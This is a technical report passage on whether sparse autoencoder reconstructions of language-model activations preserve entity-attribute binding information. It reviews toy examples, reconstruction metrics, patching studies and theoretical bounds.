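# Whether binding information survives sparse autoencoder reconstruction

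## What binding is and what a sparse autoencoder keeps

Binding is the information in a language model's activations about which attribute belongs to which entity in the current text. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. For a model to answer "Where does Bob live?" after the text "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London", its activations must link Bob to London rather than Paris. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network, to approximate these activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, hoping that each direction will represent something a person can recognize. If the approximation loses the link between Bob and London, anyone who studies the model through its SAE will see the names but not who lives where.

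The text above contains the set {Alice, Bob, London, Paris}, but so does "Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris", for which the right answer is the other city. A procedure that starts from the unordered set therefore can't be right about both texts. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, call this the binding problem and note that it arises whenever a model has to reason about two or more objects of the same kind. The pairing has to be in the model's activations, because the text has only just created it and the weights hold lasting facts, such as the capital of France.

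The same difficulty appears with vectors. Much interpretability research assumes that an activation $x$ is a weighted sum of feature vectors, $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where each $v_i$ stands for one property and most of the weights $a_i$ are zero. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that such a sum represents a set well but cannot represent order or structure, so a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck get the same vector. A model needs something more to represent which items go together. One candidate is the binding ID, a vector component shared by an entity and its attribute that marks them as a pair.

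### Where a transformer holds the pairing

Transformers, the usual kind of language model, split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintain a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its output to it. MLP layers process each position's vector separately. Attention heads move information between positions by reading from the residual stream at one position and writing to it at another.

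The vector for "London" initially contains no information about Bob, so an attention head has to add it. Information about Bob can reach the vector at "London", but not the reverse, because a position in these models can only draw on earlier positions. An SAE processes one position's vector at a time, so whether it keeps the pairing depends on what that vector contains and how much of the vector the pairing makes up.

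### From activation to reconstruction

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They write the encoder and the decoder as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The activation $x$ has $n$ entries and $f(x)$ has $M$, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ is how much of that direction to add. Lieberum and colleagues call these learned directions latents and keep the word "feature" for what the model itself represents, because the two may not coincide.

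The function $\sigma$ enforces sparsity. Early SAEs used a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, together with a penalty on the size of the values. TopK SAEs keep only the $K$ largest entries and set the rest to zero; JumpReLU SAEs zero every entry below a threshold that training sets for each latent. In all of them training minimizes a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + S(f(x)),$$

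where $S$ is the sparsity penalty: a multiple of the summed values for the early ReLU type, a multiple of the number of active latents for JumpReLU, and zero for TopK, whose rule already fixes the count. Researchers report the average number of active latents as $L_0$. A heavier penalty gives fewer active latents, which are easier to interpret, but it loses information, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain. What goes missing is the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, the object that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, study in its own right.

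The first term of the loss is a squared distance, which doesn't depend on how the model later uses $x$. Dropping a component of small magnitude therefore adds little to this term, even if the model needs that component.

A made-up case with three numbers per activation shows this. The first number stands for "Paris" and the second for "London". The third is +0.5 if the city goes with the first person in the text and −0.5 if it goes with the second. City tokens have four equally common activations: (4, 0, 0.5), (4, 0, −0.5), (0, 4, 0.5) and (0, 4, −0.5). The dictionary has four directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, and all biases are zero.

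For "London" in the text about Alice and Bob, $x$ = (0, 4, −0.5), and the four products are 0, 4, −0.5 and 0.5. A TopK SAE with $K = 1$ keeps only the 4, so $f(x)$ = (0, 4, 0, 0), the reconstruction is (0, 4, 0) and the error is (0, 0, −0.5). The reconstruction preserves the city exactly but loses the mark that ties it to Bob, which is now entirely in the error. With $K = 2$, the SAE also keeps the 0.5, and the reconstruction is exact.

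### What the usual score measures

The standard score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the error's variance divided by the activation's:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and the sums run over many tokens. One minus the FVU is the fraction explained, the form that *SharedSAE* (2026) uses. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means one no better than the mean activation repeated for every token. In the example the mean is (2, 2, 0), every activation lies at a squared distance of 8.25 from it, and the squared error with $K = 1$ is 0.25. The FVU is 0.25/8.25, or about 0.03. This SAE explains 97% of the variance and destroys all of the binding.

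An FVU of 0.03 is not unusual for real SAEs. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports FVUs between 0.01 and 0.18 across the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with most layers below 0.1.

The FVU also doesn't determine which information the error destroys. Suppose another SAE keeps the mark and shortens the city, so that (0, 4, −0.5) becomes (0, 3.5, −0.5). The squared error is again 0.25 and the FVU again 0.03, but the pairing is intact. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that even with equal squared error and equally sparse codes, two reconstructions can each preserve a linear readout that the other distorts more. Deshpande also added a term to the training loss for SAEs on GPT-2 small, which cut the average distortion of linear readouts by 10.6 to 11.4% without making the reconstruction worse.

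In some models the score is misleading for another reason. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few very large activation values put between 70 and 99.9% of the variance in middle layers along a single direction, which SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If binding lies outside the dominant direction, the 33% is the relevant figure, though it is an average over everything outside that direction.

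### Splicing, probes and patching

A more direct test is splicing: run the model up to some layer, replace the activation with its reconstruction, and let the remaining layers run on. Researchers usually measure the effect as the rise in cross-entropy, which is the model's average loss when it predicts the next token. *SharedSAE* rescales this rise into a recovered fraction,

$$\frac{\text{loss with the mean activation} - \text{loss with the reconstruction}}{\text{loss with the mean activation} - \text{original loss}},$$

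so that 1 means unchanged behavior and 0 means that the reconstruction is worth no more than the mean. Both measures average over all tokens in ordinary text, and few of those depend on who lives where. A test of binding has to ask the model about the pairing.

The location of the splice also matters. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently raised the loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although their FVUs were roughly comparable. They suggest that the residual stream is the bottleneck through which earlier layers reach all later ones, so small errors there have large effects, whereas a single layer's output is only a small part of that stream. The bottleneck is useful for studying binding. If an experimenter replaces the residual stream at every position of one layer and the model still answers "London", the reconstructions must have carried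 the pairing. After a splice into one MLP output, or at one token, the pairing may have reached the answer through activations that were not replaced.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property from activations. For example, one could collect the vectors at the city tokens of thousands of two-fact texts, label each "first person" or "second person", fit a weighted sum of the vector's entries that separates the labels, and score it on new texts. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to read, but not that the model uses it. Wattenberg and Viégas also warn that probes readily pick up redundant or spurious correlations. Here, the second person's city is also the second city in the text, so the probe might only be detecting word order.

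Researchers can also refit a probe to the reconstructions, while the model's weights stay fixed. Deshpande's modified SAEs preserved more information for refitted readouts than ordinary SAEs did, but they did worse on a task where GPT-2 itself has to work out which of two people is receiving something.

Activation patching tests what the model uses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on a source text and saves its activations, then runs it on a second text that differs in some chosen respect, replacing selected activations with the saved ones, and sees how the output changes. Here the source could be the text about Alice and Bob, and the second text could be the version with the cities exchanged, each followed by the question about Bob. If the copied activations change the answer from Paris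 to London, they were sufficient to restore the original answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activations were necessary to maintain that answer, and neither result implies the other.

Such experiments usually measure the logit difference. Before a model outputs a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit difference is the score of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, in this case London minus Paris. It does not change when something raises both scores equally, such as a general expectation that a place name comes next, but it does change with partial effects that leave the top answer the same. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most among the common metrics, but they recommend checking the individual scores as well. In a run where the model favors the wrong answer, indiscriminate damage flattens all the scores, which lowers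 the wrong answer's score and makes the difference look better.

### Three questions that can have different answers

Binding can "survive" reconstruction in three senses. In the first, the model still answers correctly when it runs on the reconstruction. In the second, a single latent represents the pairing, so a person who looks at the active latents can see that London goes with the second person. In the third, the reconstruction error holds no larger a share of the binding information than of the total variance.

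The toy example can produce several combinations of answers. We assume that a later attention head finds Bob's city by reading the third number, and we add one more SAE, whose four directions point along the four possible activations.

| Toy SAE | FVU | Can the spliced model answer? | One latent for "London, second person"? | Pairing in the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary, one active latent | 0.03 | No | No | All of it |
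| Original dictionary, two active latents | 0 | Yes | No | None |
| The same, with the city shortened to 3.5 | 0.03 | Yes | No | None |
| One direction per combination, one active latent | 0 | Yes | Yes | None |

With one active latent from the original dictionary, the mark accounts for 3% of the variance but all of the error. With two, the reconstruction is perfect, but no single latent means "London, second person". One latent fires for London in either role, and another fires for any city paired with the second person. Someone who accepts the latter as enough could reasonably say that the pairing is exposed, so an experiment has to define what counts as exposing it.

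Trained networks can behave like the exact two-latent case. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, trained a two-layer transformer to look up facts of the Alice-and-Paris kind, then trained SAEs on its activations. The reconstructions preserved full accuracy on the task. Linear probes on the original activations decoded the "joint address", the combination of entity and relation that the model uses to find each fact, with 100% accuracy, but the SAEs had no clean latent for that combination. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one member of the project, reports that the SAE on the residual stream explained 99.7% of the variance, while the best latent for each address had a mean F1 score of only 0.195. A score of 1 would mean that a latent fires on every instance of its target and on nothing else.

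### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Writers on SAEs use "dark matter" for two different things that these methods miss. Engels and colleagues mean the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. This variance can be measured, and much of it can be predicted from the activation itself.

Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), uses "dark matter" to mean features that dictionary learning may never find. His team had trained an SAE that resolved 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighborhoods. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops there and could answer questions about street intersections, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, each rarer in the data. Wattenberg and Viégas use the phrase in this sense too, but they suspect that, besides rarity, some ways of encoding relations systematically hide information from dictionary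 learning.

Neither kind implies the other. Pure noise in an activation would add to the unexplained variance without containing any feature. In the two-layer transformer, the SAE left only 0.3% of the variance unexplained, but the joint address was still missing from its list of clean latents.

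## How language models represent which attribute goes with which entity

In the toy example, the pairing was a single number with two possible values. Whether an SAE can preserve the pairing in a real model depends on how closely the real signal resembles that number. The dictionary is fixed after training, so it can hold an entry for a direction that recurs in many texts, but not for one that a model uses only once. The SAE also uses only a few latents per token, and a signal spread over many directions takes up more of them. Whether the signal varies continuously or takes a few discrete values determines how much imprecision the pairing can tolerate. To test whether the pairing survives, researchers have to splice in the SAE's reconstruction at the tokens that carry the signal.

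Researchers have learned most of what follows by changing activations inside pretrained models and observing the answers, usually on short artificial texts.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-30B texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked for one person's city. They propose that the model gives each pair an abstract number $k$, 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The activation at the entity's token encodes the entity and $k$, and the activation at the attribute's token encodes the attribute and $k$. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose number matches Bob's. In the additive form of the hypothesis,

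$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

where $\Gamma_E$ and $\Gamma_A$ are the activations at the two tokens, $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ depend only on the entity and the attribute, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ depend only on the number. The two $b$ vectors do not have to be equal. Strictly, then, Bob and Thailand share a number, and a dictionary might need one latent to represent it on people and another to represent it on countries.

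Researchers first tested whether each token's activation carries its own part of the binding information. They ran the model on two texts with different people and countries, copied the activations of the first country in one text over those of the first country in the other, and froze the activations at all other tokens. The model then linked the first person to the new country and still answered correctly about the second person. Next, they edited the model's position encodings so that the two people's activations appeared to have swapped places in the text. The answers hardly changed. Moving the countries' activations shifted the answers slightly toward whichever country came later, regardless of which person it was paired with.

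Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference $\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ by averaging over 500 samples. If binding IDs are additive, adding $\Delta_A$ to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should exchange the IDs and leave the countries unchanged. The model gave the original pairing in 99% of questions about the first person and 100% about the second before this change, and in 0% and 3% after it. Exchanging the IDs of the people instead gave 0% and 1%. Exchanging both at once brought the rates back to 97% and 99%, because the IDs matched again. Using random vectors of the same length left the rate at 97% or more. The last two results are strong evidence that the model compares IDs across tokens, and that no single token contains the whole pairing in readable form.

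The IDs are also continuous. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original IDs with various linear combinations of two difference vectors. When the two pairs received nearby vectors, accuracy fell to chance, about 50%. When the vectors were far apart, the model answered well, even with combinations that had negative coefficients. So a reconstruction could probably shift both IDs a little without harm, but one that pulled them together would make the pairs hard to tell apart.

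The same directions often recur in other texts. Feng and Steinhardt took difference vectors from other tasks and used them in texts with three people and three countries, where guessing gives 33% accuracy. Vectors from the original task gave 88%, those from texts that list all the people before all the countries 87%, those from a task about fruits 80%, those from a task about colored shapes 71%, and those from short biographies only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the interventions worked more reliably in larger models. However, they also describe one question-answering task that a model solves by another mechanism.

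The relevant positions for an SAE are the entity's token, the token right after it and the attribute's token. Which layer to use is less clear, because these interventions changed all layers at a token together.

### Order as a coordinate

When a text gives each entity one attribute, a pair's number is also its position in the list. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, asked whether the model uses this order. Their texts placed seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M"), followed by a question that named one box. They collected the activations at the box's name in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the first component tracked the order in which the boxes appeared.

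Dai and colleagues then shifted the activation for Box Z along this component at layer 8, in steps of a fixed size. In one sample, one step changed the answer from coffee to stone, the second object, and two steps changed it to map, the third. Three steps gave map again instead of the fourth object, coat, while four, five and six steps gave the fifth, sixth and seventh objects. They explain the repeat by saying that each place in the list occupies a range of values along the continuous component, so a step can land in the same range or skip one.

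Filler words at the start of the text moved every box to a later token position but left the coordinate almost unchanged, so it represents order rather than absolute position. The model uses order to find the answer, but the order signal does not by itself indicate that two things belong together. In rewritten texts where the objects and boxes were "scattered around", with nothing inside anything else, the coordinates of an object and the box that originally held it were still strongly correlated. A latent for "second in the list" could therefore fire where there is nothing to bind.

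Dai and colleagues saw similar patterns in Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5, Pythia and a Llama model fine-tuned on code. They analyzed only the activations in the question and did not establish how the model stores order in the text itself. GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, also uses a position signal to tell two names apart.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, went on to the attribute tokens in the text and gave each entity several attributes. Sean, for instance, comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm. The signal now has to represent both whose city this is and which relation it stands in. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the researchers could predict both from two to five directions. When they plotted the activations along the best two, the points formed a grid, with the entity's number along one axis and the relation's number along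 the other. (The small two-layer transformer described earlier adds an entity and a relation into an address in a comparable way.)

To test whether the model uses the grid, they moved the activation of an attribute such as "Berlin" to 10,000 points across this plane. The score for "Berlin" was highest in the cell for its own entity and relation and fell smoothly with distance from the center. Disturbing the attributes along these directions also cut accuracy sharply, but doing so along random directions had little effect.

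The grid varies more across texts than the binding-ID transfer results might suggest. Directions fitted to texts on one subject, such as cities, predicted the numbers less well on another. Adding the average difference between the two subjects' activations removed much of this drop, so the grid seems to keep its form but shift with the subject. An SAE might handle that shift with separate latents for the subject and the grid, although a threshold that works for a grid latent in texts about cities could be wrong in texts about jobs. Relations with similar meanings also had similar coordinates, so the axes reflect meaning as well as count.

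### Longer lists

Order becomes harder to use as the number of pairs grows. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how many pairs a model can hold before its recall falls halfway from its single-pair level to chance. This number ranged from 3 to at least 24 across 29 open models. An item's position in the list also helped predict which questions a model would get wrong. In seven models, predictions from position alone scored between 0.59 and 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the overlap between the entities' vectors improved the score by less than 0.005.

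What else can a model use? Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated three possibilities with one ingenious pair of texts. In the original, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second text Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the second text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. There are then four informative results:

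| Answer in the original text | What the copied activation must have carried |
|---|---|
| jam | The place of the queried pair, here second (positional mechanism) |
| ale | The identity of the queried person, Ann (lexical mechanism) |
| pie | A pointer to the answer itself, pie (reflexive mechanism) |
| tea | Nothing that changed the retrieval |

"Positional" here means a pair's place in the list. An activation can encode that place wherever its token sits, so this is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the tokens barely matters.

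The reflexive mechanism solves a word-order problem in transformers. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" cannot receive information about tea, which comes later. To answer who loves tea, the model can instead place a pointer to Tim on the token "tea" and carry that pointer through the question. To rule out that they had copied a finished answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the second text's answer with "cod", which the original never mentions. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they copied the activation from one layer later.

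The experiments covered two tasks on nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and all ten tasks on two of those models. When the text contained 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many other answers came from groups near the position it indicated, as one would expect if position were encoded imprecisely. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this, the lexical one mostly when the answer came last in its group and the reflexive one when it came first.

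A simple formula that combines all three signals reproduced the answer probabilities of Gemma 2 2B with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is identical. It represents the positional signal as a bell curve around the correct position, which is wider for positions in the middle of the list, and the other two signals as single sharp peaks. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability.

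These results change what a dictionary would have to preserve. A few directions are enough to represent order, but each entity that might appear, such as Ann or Joe, needs a distinct pointer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances (2026)* also separates a lexical subspace from an order subspace and finds that the lexical one has more dimensions. An SAE may already have a latent for "Ann", since the name recurs in ordinary text. But the direction of a latent that represents "Ann" at its own token may differ from the direction that carries information about Ann at "ale". The patching experiments copied whole activations, so they cannot show whether the two directions match.

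In Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the positional and lexical signals at the entity tokens in layers 12 to 19, and the reflexive signal in layers 6 to 12. The last token carried all three around layers 16 to 18. The model's answer also depends on the queried name in the question. When the researchers blocked attention from the last token to that name and the token after it, accuracy fell from 98% to 8%. Splicing in an SAE at the attribute tokens alone would leave part of this path untested, and splicing one in at layer 18 could not reveal what happens to the reflexive signal at layer 8.

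### Information that the model does not use

These accounts all concern how a model tracks one pairing at each token, but a token can carry more than one. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) had Qwen3-32B read 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Every description implied one of 15 traits. The researchers tried to predict the traits of all characters introduced so far from the model's activations in layer 45 of 64, at the period ending each sentence.

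One study used a probe with several sets of weights, called slots, that learned during training which slot to use for each character and token. One slot came to predict the current character's trait and another the previous character's. Accuracy over all characters and tokens was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. It was nearly perfect for the current character, high for the previous one and mostly poor for those further back, except the first. The weights of the two main slots were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the model therefore represents Alice's trait, "tall", along one direction in her sentence and along a quite different one in Bob's.

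This means a dictionary has separate entries for "this character is tall" and "the previous character is tall", and likewise for every other trait. Bogdan and Lindsey note that automatic labeling may mislabel an SAE latent that represents the previous character, because it describes each latent from the words immediately around the latent's strongest activations.

They then tested which slot the model uses. They asked the model whether anyone on the list is tall, and copied activations from a text where Alice is tall into one where she is not. Copying the activations at Alice's tokens made the model more likely to answer "yes". Copying those at Bob's tokens had almost no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's trait there. The same happened when the model had to name the tall character.

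The model does use the second slot for some questions, however. When the question was who came after Alice, changing the previous-character information on the next character's tokens changed the answer. Altering that information to give neighboring characters opposite traits also made the model more likely to report a conflict. An SAE could therefore erase the previous-character slot without affecting the answer to "Who is tall?", even though a probe would show a severe loss. It could also preserve that slot perfectly while losing the one the model needs to answer that question.

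*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) finds a related gap in the "verbalizable workspace", a set of directions that a tool called the J-lens picks out in a model's intermediate layers. Changing these directions did not alter how the three models assigned roles, such as who did what to whom, but it had a narrow effect on what two of them output about roles.

Some models may not bind in these ways. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where one word has to serve two pairings. Qwen3-32B barely beat guessing and larger open models made frequent errors, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly answered correctly. Either Claude and Gemini can store two pairings at one token or they spread them over neighboring tokens. We cannot tell which from the patching experiments, which were all run on open models.

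### When the facts change

In the examples so far, the text states each pairing once and never changes it. Suppose instead that it says Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, then adds an instruction to swap the boxes' contents. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found that the four Gemma and Llama models they tested mostly don't rewrite the pairings right after the swap. Information about the swap passes forward through later tokens, and the model applies it at the end of the question. If the question is about Box R, the model then retrieves "sock" from the place where the word first appeared, still with its original ID. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, likewise conclude that models combine the information at the last token, once the question is known, rather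 than updating the state token by token.

Splicing SAEs in at the tokens just after the swap and looking for a complete new set of pairings would be a poor test, because the new pairing may exist only at the end of the question, and only for the box that the question names.

Oh and Demberg also examined how attention heads find the right object. An attention head computes a query vector at the position that is reading and a key vector at every earlier position, and it attends most where query and key match. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers shifted the queries of the relevant heads from one binding ID toward another. This changed which pair received the most attention in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for random directions. When they shifted the matching keys as well, the pair changed in only 12% of cases, as expected if the heads compare binding IDs. The same pattern was weak in Gemma 3 12B,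 and in the two Llama models the keys carried most of the signal.

In Gemma 2 9B, shifting only the boxes' keys moved the heads' attention but left the answer almost unchanged, while shifting only the objects' keys changed the answer about as much as shifting the queries did. The object token therefore matters most for this question. Since queries and keys are computed from the residual stream, a reconstruction of that stream needs to preserve the ID only along the directions these heads read.

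### How large the signal is

The accounts compare as follows on the properties that matter to a dictionary.

| Account | Directions involved | Values | Recurrence across texts | Token positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding IDs, Feng and Steinhardt | Combinations of two difference vectors work as IDs | Continuous | Good across several tasks, weak for biographies | Entity, next token, attribute |
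| Order coordinate, Dai and colleagues | One main direction | Continuous, in ranges | Same pattern in six datasets, with directions fitted to each | Entity in the question |
| Grid, Dai and colleagues | Two to five | Continuous, in cells | Shifts with the subject | Attribute |
| Three mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Not measured; pointers must distinguish entities | Order blurred, pointers sharp | Same mechanisms in ten tasks; directions not compared | Entities, queried name, last token |
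| Slots, Bogdan and Lindsey | One per trait in each slot | 15 separate traits | Same slots across 10,000 prompts and in conversations | Periods after the descriptions |

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of the activation variance in ordinary text is due to binding information. This share determines how much an SAE's squared error rises when the reconstruction loses that information.

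The additive form would make an estimate easy. With two equally common IDs, each activation lies half of $\Delta_A$ away from the average of the two. If the IDs are independent of the attributes, their share of the variance is

$$\frac{\|\Delta_A\|^2 / 4}{\text{total variance}}.$$

In the toy example, $\Delta_A$ has length 1 and the total variance is 8.25, which gives the 3% found there. Feng and Steinhardt had the vectors needed to compute the numerator, but they used them to change the model's answers.

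Ravulapalli and Chadha report the effective number of directions over which a model's entity vectors spread. The median was about 25 for models with older training recipes and 33 for newer ones. This number describes the entity vectors as a whole and does not show how much of that spread is due to binding. Ravulapalli and Chadha also cannot verify which token positions the measurements came from, and they caution that their geometric comparisons do not identify how a model stores bindings.

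The order coordinate was the first principal component of the activations that Dai and colleagues compared in 2024, so no other single direction varied more at that token and layer. In a list of boxes, the order signal may therefore be large enough for an SAE to retain if its dictionary has the direction. But the dictionary may not have it, because SAEs usually learn from ordinary text, where few tokens belong to such a list and the signal's average share of the variance must be far smaller.

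## Theoretical reasons to expect loss or survival

An SAE can lose more of the binding information at a given fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) when binding accounts for less of the variance. This follows from algebra, however the model encodes the pairing. Whether an SAE does lose binding information depends on the encoding and the training loss. Wattenberg and Viégas considered several possible encodings and argued that some would fill a dictionary with near-duplicates, while others would keep information out of it. They call their arguments conjectural and often work with idealized vectors.

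### How much binding a given error can remove

Suppose that the binding information lies in a few directions of activation space. Let $P$ be the projection onto them, which keeps the part of a vector along those directions and sets the rest to zero. Write $V$ for the total variance of the activations and $b$ for the share of it along these directions, so that $\mathbb{E}\|P(x-\bar{x})\|^2 = bV$. The part of the error along a few directions cannot be longer than the whole error, and the whole error has an average squared length of $\text{FVU} \cdot V$. Therefore

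$$\text{fraction of binding lost} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|Pe\|^2}{bV} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2}{bV} = \frac{\text{FVU}}{b}.$$

If $b$ = 0.02 and the FVU is 0.15, the ratio FVU/$b$ is 7.5. With any ratio above 1, the SAE could lose all the binding variance, which in this case would account for only 13% of its error. The SAE on the two-layer transformer's residual stream achieved an FVU of 0.003. If $b$ = 0.02 there too, that SAE can lose at most 15% of the binding variance. Binding's share is probably well above 2% in that model, because the model only looks up facts, so the actual limit would be lower.

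The ratio gives only the maximum share of binding information that can be lost. In the toy example, $b$ and the FVU were both 0.03, so the maximum was 100%. The SAE with one active latent lost all the binding information, but the SAE that shortened the city vector lost none, even though it had the same FVU.

Even a 15% loss, measured as squared error, can affect the model's answers differently depending on how it is spread across tokens. If a mark is +0.5 for the first person and −0.5 for the second, the SAE could produce this loss by shrinking every mark by 39%. That would probably do little harm, since Feng and Steinhardt found that nearby IDs still work as long as the two pairs stay far apart. The SAE could also produce the same loss by erasing the mark at 15% of the tokens, or by flipping its sign at just under 4% of them, because a flipped mark produces four times the squared error of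 a missing one.

The formula only works if $b$ and the FVU describe the same tokens and the same variance. Suppose binding accounts for 5% of the variance at tokens in lists and none elsewhere, and one token in a hundred belongs to a list. Over all text, $b$ is then about 0.0005, and even an FVU of 0.003 gives no guarantee. A useful limit would require measuring both quantities on the list tokens.

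Dominant directions, like the one Delisle and Tan found in Qwen-2.5-7B, can cause a similar error. If binding accounts for 2% of the variance outside that direction, the correct ratio divides the FVU outside it, 0.33, by 0.02. The result is above 1, so it doesn't limit how much of the binding could be lost. Dividing the overall FVU of 0.0004 by 0.02 would wrongly suggest that at most 2% of the binding is at risk. Delisle and Tan's remedy is to train the SAE on activations without the dominant component and add the component back afterwards. At the same sparsity, this lowered what they call the content reconstruction error by up to 33.9%.

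### What a sparsity budget keeps

How close an SAE comes to the ceiling depends on which components lower the loss when they are given a latent. Suppose the dictionary consists of perpendicular unit directions and each active latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$, as in a JumpReLU SAE. Activating a latent for a component of size $c$ then removes $c^2$ from the squared error, so it lowers the loss only if $c^2 > \lambda$. In the toy example, $c^2$ is 16 for the city and 0.25 for the mark, so for any $\lambda$ between those values the SAE keeps the city and drops the mark.

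The older penalty on the summed activation values has a comparable effect. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and removes those smaller than $\lambda/2$. In a TopK SAE, whether the mark survives also depends on what else is active at its token.

Frequency matters because the dictionary has a limited number of entries. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature $i$. The best choice minimizes

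$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is how often the feature occurs, $L_i$ is the loss on it when it occurs, and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. For a feature of size 1 that is either present or absent, the loss is 1 without a latent and $\lambda$ with one. A latent therefore saves $p_i(1-\lambda)$ on average, and the $N$ latents go to the $N$ most frequent features.

If the features differ in size, the saving becomes $p_i(c_i^2 - \lambda)$. With $\lambda$ = 0.05, a binding mark of size 0.5 that occurs at one token in 1,000 saves 0.0002, while a feature of size 2 that occurs at one token in 10,000 saves about 0.0004. The larger feature would therefore get the latent first, although it is ten times rarer.

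Rare features are also slower to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) derives that, for an isolated feature, the average update to its direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. With the same error, a feature active on one token in 10,000 gets, on average, a hundredth of the update of a feature active on one in 100. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) observed in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that SAEs tend to learn higher-magnitude features.

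Common features can also crowd out rare ones when they vary continuously over two or more dimensions, like a point on a circle, because an SAE can keep lowering its loss by using more and more latents for such a feature. When Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents with one very common feature of this kind, the dictionary captured only 3 million features. They do not know whether real SAEs behave like this. In their tests on artificial data, SAEs stopped using additional latents for the feature early on when it varied in length as well as direction.

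None of this is specific to binding. A small, rare signal about anything else should fare just as badly.

### Duplicates from adding

Wattenberg and Viégas start with an encoding that an SAE should handle fairly well. To represent that $y$ goes with $x$, the model adds a transformed copy of $y$:

$$z = x + Ay,$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix. At "London" in the text about Alice and Bob, $x$ would contain the direction for London and $Ay$ a transformed version of the direction for Bob. A transformer could produce something of this form, because an attention head multiplies what it reads at an earlier token by matrices before adding it at the current one.

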